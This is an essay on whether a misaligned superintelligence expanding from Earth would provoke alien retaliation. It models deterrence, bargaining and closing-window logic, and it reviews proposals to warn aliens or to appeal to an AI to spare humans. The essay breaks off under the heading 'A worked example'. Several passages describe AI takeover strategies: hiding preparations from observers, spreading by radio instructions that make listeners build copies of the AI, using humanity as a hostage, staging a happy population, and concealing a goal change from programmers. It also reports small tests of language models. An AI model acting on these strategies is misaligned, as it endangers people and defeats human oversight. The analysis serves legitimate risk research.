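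Suppose that an AI from Earth and a grabby civilization both spread at half the speed of light and meet after a billion years. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, the AI's light first reaches the civilization's front after about 670 million years. If the civilization immediately fires at Earth at 90 percent of light speed, the projectile arrives about 1.4 billion years after the AI set out. Hanson and colleagues cite an estimate that Earth will become uninhabitable for complex life in about 1.1 billion years. Unless someone had intervened to keep the planet habitable, the strike would hit a planet with no life more complex than microbes. Such a civilization might threaten humanity's descendants elsewhere, but it gives no one on Earth today a reason to fear for the planet.

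The estimate depends on an argument about how early humans are. If life has to pass n very improbable steps to reach humanity's level, the chance that it has done so by time t rises as tⁿ. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as a middle value for n. Most advanced life should then appear late, on planets that last much longer than Earth, which makes it surprising that humans are here already. They explain this by proposing that grabby civilizations will soon have taken everything, so a species like ours has to appear before then or not at all. They infer that these civilizations spread quickly because we don't see any, and those spreading more slowly than about a third of light speed would probably be visible from Earth as enormous patches in the sky.

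Each part of this is open to question. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) uses the shared history of life and Earth's surface to challenge the idea of improbable steps, and proposes that the evolution of humans, or something like them, was more predictable than the model implies. Kipping left the steps out of his calculation partly because of this dispute, so his result is only a limit on how common expanders can be. On his most cautious assumptions, filling half the universe by now would have taken one launch per 240,000 galaxies, instead of one per million.

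Other critics reject the inference from earliness itself. They compare it to the Doomsday argument, which concludes that humanity will probably die out soon because people alive today would otherwise be unusually early in human history. The same reasoning can also count against grabby civilizations. If they are going to fill the universe, most observers will live inside them, far in the future. Someone who did not know when or where they lived should then expect to be one of those observers, and would be surprised to find themselves living early, in an unclaimed region. Whether our earliness is evidence for or against grabby civilizations depends on what one pretends not to know beforehand, and there is no agreed way to choose.

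The model also assumes that grabby civilizations are easy to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* accepts that the empty sky is evidence against conspicuous expansion, but argues that it doesn't rule out machines that spread quietly. Such machines could be much closer than the model's estimates suggest, and could have reached the solar system long before there was anyone on Earth to notice them.

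## Whether attacking would be a sound choice for the watchers

Watchers who could hit Earth might still decide not to, because a failed attack could leave them worse off than doing nothing. In a 2013 paper, Korhonen examined at length whether aliens would wipe out a young humanity simply because it might threaten them one day. The "MAD" in the paper's title stands for mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Korhonen didn't consider a superintelligence, and involving one changes several of his answers.

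### The case against striking first

Korhonen assumes that civilizations weigh risks against benefits, that nothing travels faster than light, and that technology eventually reaches limits beyond which nobody can make their homes much safer. He also assumes that no defence stops every attack and no attack is certain to succeed completely. As a worst case, he supposes that neither side can convince the other that it is peaceful.

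His most debatable assumption is that a civilization with no retaliation to fear has little need to destroy anyone. He supports it by comparing four outcomes, shown in the table with humanity as the possible victim.

| | Humanity can never be a threat | Humanity might become a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Aliens attack | Aliens are no safer than before | Humanity may retaliate |
| Aliens do not attack | Aliens are no less safe, and humanity may cooperate | Humanity may attack or cooperate |

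If humanity can never be a threat, aliens who attack it gain no security and lose a possible trading partner. Only aliens with something to fear from humanity have a reason to strike, and Korhonen infers that they must also fear its revenge.

To escape punishment, attackers must identify every target that matters, hit those targets hard enough, and permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate. There must also be no third civilization able and willing to strike them. Korhonen multiplies the four probabilities:

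P(punished) = 1 − P(identified) × P(hit) × P(destroyed) × P(no third party)

Attackers who are 95 percent sure of each still face an 18.5 percent chance of punishment. At 90 percent, the chance is 34 percent.

To judge whether that would deter anyone, he draws on nuclear strategy. One analysis assumed that the ability to destroy any ten cities was enough to deter the United States or Russia. Even the ten largest American cities hold only about 7.9 percent of the country's population, so he suggests that an expected loss of 1 to 10 percent of everything a civilization has may be enough to deter it. If a single fast probe could ruin the attackers' home planet, they would want the chance of punishment to be below 10 percent, or even below 1 percent. By his formula, they would have to be about 97.4 percent sure of each of the four conditions to get the chance below 10 percent, and 99.75 percent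 sure to get it below 1 percent.

Korhonen doubts that anyone could be so sure about strangers. He imagines a 16th-century invader who sees sailboats off a modern beach resort and wrongly concludes that his war galleon could defeat the locals. An advanced civilization might even imitate a primitive one to lure aggressors into revealing themselves. Attackers could learn to judge unfamiliar enemies reliably only by surviving wars with many of them, and he expects such wars to be rare.

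Survivors of the attack would know that someone was willing to exterminate them. Witnesses would know it too, and might decide that they did not want such a neighbor. These witnesses might be colonies of the victim, or relatives of the attackers who feared being caught up in the revenge.

Korhonen assumes the four probabilities behind these percentages for illustration and does not estimate them. His formula probably overstates the danger for any given level of confidence, because some survivors would rather hide than take revenge, and because good intelligence would make several of the conditions more likely to all hold at once. More importantly, the formula covers only the risk of attacking, and watchers also have to consider what will happen if they don't attack.

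### Frightened neighbors

Korhonen makes an exception for what he calls single-system civilizations, which may have industry throughout their own solar system but live on only one or a few worlds. They don't want anyone else's stars, but they are easy to destroy and can't tell what a distant stranger intends. They may see the ability to travel between stars as a threat, because any fast starship can serve as a weapon. He imagines a human probe accidentally damaging a civilization that lives quietly in a system humans thought was empty. The civilization feels it must strike back before more probes arrive.

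An expansionist AI would risk provoking an attack on Earth at every star it visited. A civilization confined to one star system might be able to hit Earth, but would have little hope of hunting down an AI that had already spread. An attack made out of fear could therefore kill many humans and do very little to protect the civilization that launched it.

Mutual fear can cause a war that neither side wants, which theorists call a Hobbesian trap. *A Game of Stars* (Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis, 2018) applies this idea to contact with aliens whose language humans may be unable to translate. Suppose that each of two civilizations values lasting peace at 4, attacking a peaceful neighbor at 3, a war in which both attack at 2, and being attacked while staying peaceful at 0. If p is the chance that the other side attacks, staying peaceful is worth 4(1 − p) on average, and attacking is worth 3(1 − p)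 + 2p. Attacking is better whenever p is above one third, even though both sides prefer peace.

*Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap* (Kuusela and Roy, 2024) simulates civilizations whose technology grows at different speeds. A civilization can hide, attack or do nothing, and it gets only noisy evidence of how advanced the others are. Its worst outcome is its own destruction, but attacking also carries a penalty that mostly represents moral reluctance. In the simulations, selfish civilizations always produced a warlike universe. Even civilizations that preferred not to harm anyone sometimes attacked a growing neighbor when they were unsure of its intentions.

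This doesn't refute Korhonen, because Kuusela and Roy leave out most of what he thinks would deter an attacker. They assume that attacks arrive instantly, that a stronger attacker always destroys its target completely, and that nobody strikes purely for revenge. These assumptions are unrealistic for civilizations hundreds of light-years apart, but they are much closer to realistic for old machines hidden in the solar system, watching an AI that has not yet left Earth.

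Jebari and Asker (2024), in *Saved by the Dark Forest*, are more hopeful. They argue that finding one civilization nearby would suggest that many others existed unseen by humans, and that something was preventing them from attacking. Whether this would protect Earth depends on what is stopping them. If everyone is afraid of witnesses, the watchers should be too. But if the old powers keep the peace by destroying anyone who expands aggressively, they would attack an expansionist AI.

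Dam shows how much depends on these unseen parties. In one of his examples, an agent has found a neighbor that is certain to attack it every turn, and each attack has a 99 percent chance of destroying it. With nobody else involved, the agent can expect to be present for 2.63 of three turns if it keeps striking the neighbor, but only 1.91 if it does nothing. An unseen party might punish the agent for striking, however, or might destroy the neighbor, making a strike unnecessary. If the agent assumes nothing about what unseen parties would do, striking is sure to have the better expected result only when the chance that one of them acts is at most 44.5 percent. This limit falls to 3.9 percent when the agent plans 200 turns ahead.

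The limit is below 50 percent for every course of action, including doing nothing, so the result does not favor restraint over attack. The result also does not apply to an agent that knows every alternative would destroy it. Watchers facing a runaway AI might believe they were in this position.

### A closing window

Humans went from hunting and gathering to launching the Voyager probes in about 10,000 years. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* concludes that rivals can appear so quickly that a vulnerable civilization has a strong motive to hide from others or destroy them. A superintelligence might build an interstellar industry within decades. Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, argues that an alien AI would threaten humanity's existence, drawing partly on the Dark Forest hypothesis, the idea that civilizations hide from or attack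 one another because they cannot trust strangers. Aliens could reason the same way about an AI from Earth.

Suppose that the watchers are stronger than the AI today, expect to be weaker in a century, and believe that the AI will eventually want their stars. According to the closing window argument, they should fight while they can still win.

Political scientists have studied the same problem among states. Dam summarizes work by Robert Powell and Colin Krainin in which a declining state fights a rising one if power shifts between them faster than a bargain could make up for. A bargain spares both sides the destruction of war. Suppose, for illustration, that the disputed stars are worth 100 and a war would destroy 10 of that. If the watchers have a 90 percent chance of winning today, fighting now is worth 0.9 × 90, or 81, to them. The AI could promise to leave them 81 without a fight. But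 if their chance of winning falls to 50 percent in a century, the AI could then get 45 by fighting, so it would have no reason to leave them more than 55. The watchers therefore have no reason to believe the promise unless the AI can bind its future self.

Fear of revenge restrains the watchers much less if they expect the AI to take everything. Korhonen's attackers can stay safe by leaving humanity alone, but these watchers can't. A 34 percent risk of punishment looks acceptable beside an 80 percent risk of losing everything by waiting. If the AI was going to attack them anyway, its retaliation might leave them no worse off.

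Some Americans made a similar argument early in the Cold War. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed that the United States deliberately bring about a war with the Soviet Union before the Soviets had enough thermonuclear weapons to threaten it. In Korhonen's reconstruction, the group reasoned that if there is some chance of war every year, war is certain to happen eventually, and that a later war would be more destructive. The United States did not attack, and the two countries never went to war with each other.

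The advocates assumed that the yearly chance of war would not fall. A constant 1 percent yearly chance adds up to about 63 percent over a century and approaches certainty after that. But if the chance starts at 1 percent and halves every 20 years, war has only about a 25 percent chance of ever happening. Unlike the Soviet Union, which could lose interest in war, a paperclip maximizer would keep wanting its neighbors' planets. The closing window argument is therefore stronger against a resource-hungry AI than it was against the Soviets, provided the watchers know what kind of AI they face.

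The watchers also need to be close enough to strike in time. The AI's rapid growth makes waiting more dangerous, but it also makes an attack less likely to succeed. By the time a projectile from 100 light-years away hit Earth, an AI expanding at half the speed of light would hold thousands of stars. Suppose watchers at that distance had a 5 percent chance of destroying its ability to retaliate, and were 95 percent sure of each of the other three conditions in Korhonen's formula. Their risk of punishment would be about 96 percent. They would do better to spend their resources defending their own stars. The argument for hitting Earth early is serious only for watchers in the solar system or a few light-years away.

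Even these watchers have a reason to wait, because they fear witnesses. If they attacked before the AI had launched anything, distant observers would see only that someone had exterminated an inhabited planet. Once the AI was taking other stars, those observers might regard an attack on it as self-defence, and some might join in. But by then, destroying Earth might no longer stop the AI.

Watchers also can't easily know that every alternative to attack is fatal. They might be able to flee or hold their border, and another civilization might stop the AI before it reached them.

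### Why they have not acted already

If old, powerful watchers live nearby and regard a superintelligence as a mortal threat, it is strange that they have let humans come so close to building one. They could have redirected an asteroid toward Earth a million years ago, when nobody here could resist. Korhonen calls it a "deeply flawed strategy" to wait until the victims have technology. A commenter on *Hidden universal expansion* thinks the aliens would not need to work out which planets might produce intelligent life, because they could send self-replicating weapons to every planet with little effort.

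This early intervention objection does not apply to distant watchers, who could not have known about humanity in time. It is also weaker than it may seem for resident watchers. Suppose someone initially gives a 6 percent chance to resident watchers who destroy life early, 1 percent to those who wait and strike late, 3 percent to those who never strike, and 90 percent to there being none. Humanity's survival rules out the first group. The chance of any resident watchers then falls from 10 percent to about 4 percent, but the chance of late strikers stays at about 1 percent. So survival is not evidence against late strikers in particular. The objection still makes it hard to see why any watchers would choose to wait and strike late, and thus why that possibility should get even 1 percent.

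One possible reason is that young civilizations are worth studying. Vinding's *Can we confidently dismiss the existence of near aliens?* suggests that an expanding civilization might watch Earth to predict what kinds of expanders it will eventually meet elsewhere. If civilizations are rare, each new example is very informative, and interfering would spoil the evidence. The distant expanders may be AIs, so the watchers might particularly want to see what kind of AI humans build. Vinding does not think the main purpose of watching could be to prevent a threat, since the watchers would presumably have removed it long ago.

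This motive is hard to reconcile with destroying humanity at the last moment. Vinding argues that watchers who wanted information would probably be willing to intervene occasionally to keep humans from destroying themselves, because they would learn more from a civilization that survived. Stopping an AI that was about to kill everyone would serve the same purpose.

Watchers might also wait out of respect for humanity's autonomy. Bostrom describes parents who hope their child will take over the family farm. They could legally inject a serum to guarantee this, but they might refuse because they want the child to choose freely. He adds that constraints like this may stop applying later. For example, watchers might let humans run their own planet but not release something that would consume other people's planets. However, watchers who had respected humans enough to leave them alone for so long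 would have a strong reason to warn them before using force.

Watchers may also be hoping for the cooperative superintelligence that Bostrom thinks the cosmic host would welcome. Killing humanity early would remove the danger, but it would also remove that chance. Suppose that there is a chance g of a welcome AI worth G to the watchers, and a chance b of a hostile one that would cost them L if it got away. If they fail to stop a hostile AI with probability f, waiting is better than killing humanity early when

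g × G > b × f × L

If the AI is equally likely to be welcome or hostile, and the watchers would lose 1,000 times as much from a hostile AI as they would gain from a welcome one, they should wait only if their chance of failing to stop a hostile AI later is below 0.1 percent.

Watchers who deliberately waited must have been very confident that they could intervene at the last moment. Vinding expects the probes of a civilization millions of years ahead of humanity to be far more powerful than a self-improving AI that started with human technology. But if the watchers have that much control, they are not running out of time to act, and they probably don't need to destroy a planet to stop a machine on it. Watchers who do need to destroy it would have been wiser to act earlier.

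A late, brutal attack remains possible if the watchers arrived recently, underestimated how fast AI would develop, left behind simple machines with orders to strike at some threshold, or don't care how many people die. These cases pose a much smaller threat than the general idea of powerful watchers suggests.

### Cheaper ways to stop an AI

Before the AI exists, a warning is probably the watchers' easiest response. They could tell humans what they would not tolerate, and prove that they were real by doing something humans could not. A warning would end their secrecy and spoil any study that depended on it. It might also fail, because some developers could go ahead in secret, and a superintelligence that learned about the watchers could prepare for them. If it failed, watchers who were strong enough could still use force.

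Once the AI exists, watchers nearby might be able to disable it without killing its makers. Another reader of *Hidden universal expansion* notes that a civilization could attack with tiny machines or take over its enemy's information systems, and an outsider would not recognize either as a war. Either method would suit watchers who feared witnesses. The AI's computers would also be a much smaller target than a planet's population.

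If the watchers stopped only the AI, humans could build another. If each intervention has a 1 percent chance of failing and humans build 100 dangerous AIs over the centuries, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one escapes. Watchers who put no value on human lives might prefer to end the risk by wiping out humanity. Others could permanently limit the computers humans can build, which would be a serious loss of freedom but would leave people alive.

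Distant watchers will probably have to rely on containment. This avoids the hardest parts of Korhonen's attack because they would only have to stop whatever crosses their border. But they would have to guard that border for as long as the AI lasted, and containment would not be enough for watchers who wanted to protect everyone in the AI's path.

Negotiation could let the watchers contain the AI with fewer resources. Korhonen argues that even very unequal civilizations can gain from trade, because each can specialize in what it gives up least to produce. This gives the AI a reason to trade with its neighbors while they can defend themselves, but not to spare them once it could gain more by taking their planets apart. He also thinks that only a physical visit could verify a distant civilization's promises. Watchers inside the solar system could make such a visit, and might insist on inspecting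 every probe before launch. In the closing window argument, the obstacle to a bargain was that the watchers would have to trust the AI's future self. They would not have to if inspectors could destroy a probe that broke the agreement.

### Destroying what the attacker wants

Watchers who doubted they could hold their border might threaten a scorched-earth defence, destroying their own resources if the AI invaded. One participant in the discussion of *Hidden universal expansion* calls this the most effective defence there is, because it can work against an opponent of any strength. Nobody who wants resources should invade if they would gain only ruined planets and suffer some damage themselves.

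The defender has to be able to ruin nearly everything. If the stars are worth V to the attacker, conquering them costs C, and the defender can destroy a fraction d of their value, then invading does not pay when

(1 − d)V < C

If conquering the stars uses up resources equal to a tenth of their value, the defender must be able to destroy more than 90 percent of that value to make conquest a net loss. This would be particularly difficult against a paperclip maximizer, which can use rubble as raw material. The defender would have to scatter the matter or waste the energy beyond recovery, perhaps while under attack.

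The AI could make the same threat to protect itself. This might deter a grabby civilization that wanted the AI's stars, but not watchers who only wanted to prevent a future competitor. Another participant in the discussion points out that forcing a rival to destroy its own resources is a good way to get rid of it. Ruining the solar system would therefore give such watchers what they wanted, unless they cared about the people living there. In that case, the AI could use humanity as a hostage.

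Each side's threat also has to be believable. Once an invasion has begun, the defender would have little reason to destroy its own home, so it may need a machine that does so automatically. A powerful attacker might respond by committing just as firmly to invade anyway. One commenter compares this to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If both sides commit irreversibly before learning of the other's commitment, the attacker invades and the defender destroys everything, though both would have preferred almost any settlement.

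## Whether fear of retaliation would restrain the AI

If humans can work out that seizing the galaxy might provoke someone powerful, a superintelligence can too. Whatever its goals are, it will probably achieve less if someone destroys it. It might therefore leave other stars alone out of self-interest, and then watchers who object to expansion would have no reason to attack Earth. If this objection is right, the more certain retaliation is, the less likely the AI is to provoke it, which weakens the argument that the AI would bring retaliation on Earth.

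The objection relies on Bostrom's distinction between prudential reasons, which would motivate any superintelligence, and moral reasons, which might not. The difference would matter wherever the watchers were weak or absent. An AI with moral motives would spare a planet of defenceless farmers because killing them is wrong, while a purely prudential AI would spare them only if it needed them or feared whoever might avenge them.

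Prudence can also be temporary. Bostrom points out that some prudential reasons for good behavior depend on particular kinds of uncertainty, which a better-informed agent may no longer have. A new AI doesn't know whether it has strong neighbors, so it has reason to be careful. If it later finds that it has none, or that it could beat them, that reason disappears. It might lose very little by looking around first, since a century is negligible on an astronomical timescale.

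### How large the threat has to be

Suppose an AI can expand and gain R galaxies, with a probability p that watchers destroy it and leave it with nothing. Or it can restrain itself and safely keep a smaller share, r. If U measures how much it values each outcome, it expands when

(1 − p)U(R) + pU(0) > U(r)

If having nothing is worth zero, this is the same as

p < 1 − U(r)/U(R)

The table applies the rule to three AIs that must choose between one safe galaxy and a risky hundred.

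| How the AI values galaxies | Value of 1 galaxy compared with 100 | It expands if the risk of destruction is below |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to their number | 1% | 99% |
| By the square root of their number | 10% | 90% |
| It gets 99% of the value from the first one | 99% | 1% |

Fear of retaliation would restrain the last AI well but the first very poorly, and the first is the resource-hungry kind that watchers have most reason to fear. The middle AI, like humans, prefers one certain galaxy to a 1 percent chance of a hundred, yet it would accept an 89 percent risk of destruction to get the hundred. An AI that looks modest can therefore still be very hard to deter.

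The AI would be even harder to deter if it could take more galaxies. If it could take all 20 billion that humanity might affect, and valued them in proportion to their number, it would expand unless the risk exceeded 99.999999995 percent. Watchers could deter it more easily by letting it keep more galaxies. If they allowed it 50 out of 100, a risk just above 50 percent would be enough. This is closer to a bargain than a threat, and it would only suit watchers who could spare 50 galaxies.

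The rule also works only if an AI that stays at home is safe. Some of the watchers described earlier object to any superintelligence, whether or not it expands. If the AI thinks they are equally likely to attack either way, it gains nothing from restraint and may as well take what it can. A threat deters only when it comes with a believable promise to spare those who comply, and watchers who have never announced their rule have made no such promise.

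### Whose losses count

In the formula, p is the chance that watchers destroy the AI, which may be very different from the chance that they destroy Earth. An AI that had already spread to thousands of stars would almost certainly survive a strike on Earth, so the threat of such a strike would not deter even the AI in the table's last row. Everyone on Earth might die, but a misaligned AI might not count that as a loss.

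An aligned AI would take retaliation against Earth into account because it cares about the people watchers could kill. Watchers who can reach Earth but can't destroy the AI therefore have leverage over an aligned AI that they lack over a misaligned one, just as kidnappers have no leverage over someone who is indifferent to the hostage. A misaligned AI can foresee the retaliation and go ahead anyway because others will suffer it, which is probably the best answer to the objection that the argument undercuts itself.

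Watchers in the solar system are better placed to destroy the AI itself, since they could strike before it launched anything. Even a resource-hungry AI might hold back if it knew they were there. But they have stayed hidden, so the AI would have very little evidence that they exist.

Fear could also make the AI more secretive instead of more restrained. Suppose an AI values galaxies in proportion to their number, and can either settle for one or try to take 100 at a 50 percent risk of being destroyed. If hiding its preparations would cut that risk to 10 percent, its expected gain from trying for 100 would rise from 50 galaxies to 90, so it should be willing to use up to 44 galaxies' worth of resources on hiding.

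An AI could also lower the risk of retaliation by spreading quickly. James_Miller and avturchin think the fastest way would be to send other civilizations a radio message with instructions that, if followed, would build a copy of the AI and let it take over. Because the message would travel at light speed, its victims would see nothing of the AI before the message arrived. But it could succeed only where someone was listening and reckless enough to build what it described, and the AI would still need probes to reach uninhabited star systems.

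### A warning to the neighbors

Miller is an economist at Smith College, and avturchin is Alexey Turchin, whose survey of alien dangers appeared earlier. In 2025 they proposed that humanity, while it still controls its own transmitters, warn other civilizations that Earth may soon produce a hostile superintelligence. The broadcast would advise listeners not to run or build anything based on a signal from Earth until they had verified that no malicious AI was in charge here.

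They hope this would make a takeover slightly less attractive to the AI. An AI that tried to seize Earth might fail and be destroyed, and the faster it could expand after succeeding, the more risk it should accept. Warned neighbors would slow its expansion and so reduce what it could gain. Under the decision rule, though, the effect on a resource-hungry AI would be small. Reducing the gain from 100 galaxies to 50 would lower the risk of failure it would accept only from 99 percent to 98.

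The message is also meant to protect humans. Watchers who had received a warning might treat humanity better, whatever they did about the AI. Humanity could also use the message to ask aliens to favor any AI that had treated its creators well, and promise to do the same for AIs built by aliens. An AI that expected to meet such aliens would have a practical reason to keep humans alive and give them decent lives. Even if no alien heard the message, it would end up in the AI's training data and might lead the AI to take the possibility of aliens more seriously.

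James_Miller and avturchin would transmit with existing equipment, such as the Deep Space Network, which communicates with spacecraft. They suggest aiming at clusters of Sun-like stars in the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away. They argue that nearby aliens probably know about Earth already, and that distant ones would have longer to prepare. A distant target would also keep the AI uncertain, since it would have to wait about 5 million years without a reply before concluding that nobody was there. They imagine a "reverse dark forest" in which civilizations stay quiet so that no misaligned AI can be sure it is alone. But an AI willing to accept a 99 percent risk could expand without finding out whether it is alone.

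They concede that the plan has drawbacks. Aliens who believed the warning might distrust everything Earth sent later, even if humans went on to build an aligned AI. Campaigning for the plan would look strange to most people and could damage the credibility of AI safety work. They are less worried about revealing Earth's position, since its atmosphere has shown signs of life for hundreds of millions of years. They add that a simulator might keep a world running longer if its inhabitants did something as interesting as contacting aliens, and that people who expect to build a hostile AI might do well to listen for alien messages, in case a friendlier AI has sent one.

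In the discussion below the proposal, one reader argued that only aliens at about humanity's stage would need the advice, and that this stage lasts a couple of centuries at most. More advanced aliens would presumably have solved the problem or be AIs themselves. Others replied that sending messages takes few resources compared with the possible benefit, and that older civilizations could still help or apply the rule about creators.

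Another reader asked whether a twin of Earth at Proxima Centauri, the star nearest the Sun, could detect the signal. Supporters answered that advanced civilizations would have much larger receivers, perhaps as wide as a planet's orbit, but nobody offered a calculation. This gap is serious because a superintelligence could work out how far the signal would carry, and it would hardly change its plans over a broadcast it knew to be undetectable.

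If the AI sent ships to Andromeda at 90 percent of light speed, they would arrive about 280,000 years after the warning. One supporter hoped the Andromedans would use that time to build defences, defeat the ships, and then avenge humanity in thanks. But light from the AI's own construction projects would give them nearly the same notice if they could see it, so the broadcast adds much only if the AI hides its work or spreads by radio. One critic doubted that a warning would slow the AI and thought it might just as easily make the AI hurry. That is plausible for an AI seeking resources, because every year of delay gives the warned civilizations more time to arm.

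### Sparing the makers

*An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (Miller, Häggström, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2023) is an open letter to a future machine that neither loves nor hates people, and it offers selfish reasons to keep them alive. Several of these reasons involve aliens. Treating humans well might show other civilizations that the AI can be trusted, and humans could serve as its ambassadors to biological species. Miller and colleagues also warn the AI against killing everyone and re-creating some humans later for show, because aliens who had picked up old broadcasts from Earth might detect the fraud. They add that any aliens watching Earth evidently don't object to biological life, since it still exists here, but might destroy an AI that tried to replace it with paperclips.

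An AI would lose much less by sparing humans than by giving up expansion. If there are 10^18 stars within reach, a resource-hungry AI that leaves one to its makers loses a billionth of a billionth of the total. It should accept that loss if doing so raises its chance of keeping the rest by more than that fraction. A fear of aliens that is far too weak to stop the AI from expanding might therefore still save human lives. The loss is larger at the start, when the AI has only the solar system and working around people would slow it down.

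*Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* makes the longest case for this kind of restraint, and finds that the restraint depends partly on how the AI makes decisions. An AI that considers only what its actions cause would spare humans if it expected this to bring it allies or prevent an attack. An AI that treats its own choices as evidence about the world might choose mercy as a sign that it is the kind of agent that gets along with others, or ruthlessness as a sign that it is the kind that survives. The motive for restraint is strongest for an AI that reasons as if it were choosing for every agent that thinks as it does. If it wants similar AIs elsewhere to be trustworthy, it has a reason to be trustworthy itself.

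Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest that AIs may not need such signals, because two AIs could inspect each other's minds or jointly build a third AI that both trust. The essay replies that an AI that opens its mind to a stranger reveals its weaknesses, and the stranger may be clever enough to fake what it shows in return. An AI can instead offer its living, flourishing creators as evidence without exposing itself.

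An AI could also fake this evidence. The essay quotes a friend's suggestion that the AI might alter people so that they smiled for the cameras, and acknowledges having no strong answer. From many light-years away, it may be impossible to tell a happy population from a staged one. If sparing its makers would take so few resources that even a ruthless AI could do it, a stranger would learn very little about the AI's character from their survival. The essay suggests that real generosity would be stronger evidence, but that also gives the AI more reason to fake it.

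The AI might have reasons to kill people that outweigh its concern for its reputation. Humans could build a second AI or side with an alien rival, and the essay accepts that an AI that plans far ahead might remove that danger early. One reader of the letter, answering as an AI that wanted only to make squiggles, said it would keep humans while they might be useful but would eventually work out whether they were. Its uncertainty therefore wouldn't protect them for long. Another reader worried that such appeals could save people from extinction but leave them with lives not worth living.

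Other arguments for mercy don't depend on aliens. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) argues from a simple model that an acquisitive AI would stop short of taking everything from humans under surprisingly weak conditions. He draws partly on the idea that a ruler with a stake in everything its subjects produce does better by letting them prosper. This might protect humans while their work was worth something to the AI, but it gives the AI no reason to leave distant stars alone. In *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, Miller (2023) cautiously guessed that humanity had a 10 to 40 percent chance of survival, and said its best hope was an unaligned AI that saw some practical benefit in keeping people.

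Even if these appeals worked, the AI could still provoke retaliation. It could give its makers a comfortable reserve and take every other star it could reach. Watchers defending their homes would object as much as before. The humans would be much better off than if the AI had killed them, but they would be bystanders to any attack.

### The danger of thinking about aliens

All of these plans require the AI to take distant minds seriously, which might make it easier to manipulate. To predict what an alien superintelligence wants, the AI may have to model it in detail. A good enough model would amount to a hostile mind running on the AI's computers, and it might influence the AI or escape.

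A distant mind could blackmail the AI even if the AI never escaped. For example, the AI might conclude that a distant paperclip maximizer would do something terrible unless the AI adopted paperclips as its own goal and hid the change from its programmers. If it were disposed to give in to such threats, it might comply without ever receiving a message. It might also come to believe that it was probably in a simulation run by the distant mind, and act to please the simulator. If the aliens it imagined were detailed enough to be conscious, it could harm them just by thinking about them.

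The obvious precaution is to design early AIs that don't think about aliens, since no known task requires it. This could be difficult, because a curious AI would wonder why it sees no sign of them. The danger also may not be real, since an AI able to simulate a hostile superintelligence should usually be powerful enough to control it. The worry is more serious for an AI whose designers have limited how much of its ability it uses, because the mind it simulated would not have those limits.

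The precaution of keeping an AI from thinking about watchers would also keep it from fearing them, so fear of retaliation wouldn't restrain it if its makers lost control. Teaching it to respect watchers instead would create a different weakness, because anyone who could pass for a watcher might then be able to command it.

### Tests on language models

A few experiments have tested whether existing AI models will defer to cosmic norms when told to. *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, a 2026 forum post, describes the main ones. "ECL" stands for evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that agents who reason alike should cooperate even if they never meet, because each one's choice is evidence of what the others will choose.

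The experimenter started with a 37-clause set of principles modeled on an early version of the constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. Six simulated delegates proposed amendments to each clause. According to the project's page, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, five represented schools of ethics, such as Kantianism, and the sixth represented the cosmic host. A language model combined the results into two constitutions, one based on a 10 percent chance that the host exists and the other on a 90 percent chance.

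Models then read one of these constitutions, or none, and responded to 30 scenarios drawn from science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myth. In each scenario they chose among an answer that put human welfare first, one that put reducing suffering first, and one that followed the cosmic norms. The models included versions of Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT, and several open models. Most tests were run three times.

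Without a constitution, the models rarely chose the cosmic norms. Gemini 3 Pro chose them in 18 percent of cases, the Claude Opus models in 3 to 7 percent, and the GPT models in 0 to 11 percent. Claude tended to put humans first, and GPT tended to put suffering first. The 90 percent constitution raised Gemini 3 Pro's figure to 35 percent, while the 10 percent one lowered it by 15 points. Claude Opus 4.6 moved by only 3 points under the 90 percent constitution, equivalent to a different answer on about one scenario out of 30. GPT-5.1 became less likely to choose the cosmic answer.

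Another constitution left out aliens and simulations and kept only abstract principles, such as choosing the policy one would want similar agents to follow. It still raised Gemini 3 Pro's figure by 25 points, compared with 17 for the 90 percent version. The experimenter takes this as a sign that Gemini was responding to the reasoning as well as to the exotic setting. But the abstract constitution also lacked a rule prioritizing the prevention of severe suffering, which might explain part of the difference, because that rule had pushed several models away from the cosmic answer in at least one scenario.

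The experimenter also had models discuss Bostrom's draft at length. They tended to advise against broadcasting to aliens or expanding aggressively. Gemini objected that Bostrom was betting humanity's future on the universe being "a polite society", and described a "False God Exploit", in which an attacker exploits an AI's deference to cosmic powers. A copy of Claude Opus 4.1 that was supposed to lean toward the cosmic host gave in to its critic after just over 20 turns.

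These results are weak evidence about a runaway superintelligence. Other language models wrote the scenarios, there were few runs, and a constitution placed in a prompt may have much less effect than one used in training. The models had also been trained to be helpful and harmless, so their advice against aggressive expansion may reflect that training. More importantly, the scenarios tested what a model would prioritize, but not whether a threat of destruction would deter it from taking a prize. The project has since added strategic games, which could come closer to testing deterrence.

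One failure bears on deterrence more directly, because whether a threat deters an AI depends on what the AI believes about it. In two group discussions, Gemini 3 Pro had the text of the 10 percent constitution but insisted that it expressed 90 percent confidence in the cosmic host. The other models corrected it with exact quotations, but in one of the discussions it never accepted the correction and accused them of hallucinating. The experimenter could not reproduce the behavior later and suspects it was a quirk of a model that Google was retiring.

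## How much the risk adds to the cost of misalignment

If a misaligned AI takes control of Earth, humans lose a great deal whether or not anyone in space objects. Retaliation makes this worse only if it destroys something humans still have, and it counts against misalignment only if an aligned AI would have exposed them to less of it. One formula captures both conditions:

added cost = q(a₁h₁S₁ − a₂h₂S₂)

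Here q is the chance that someone who objects to expansion and can act is within reach of Earth, and a is the chance that the AI's actions draw a response. S is what humans have left when the response arrives, on a scale where 1 is everything they would have with an aligned AI, and h is the share of S that the response destroys. The subscript is 1 for a misaligned AI and 2 for an aligned one.

### A worked example

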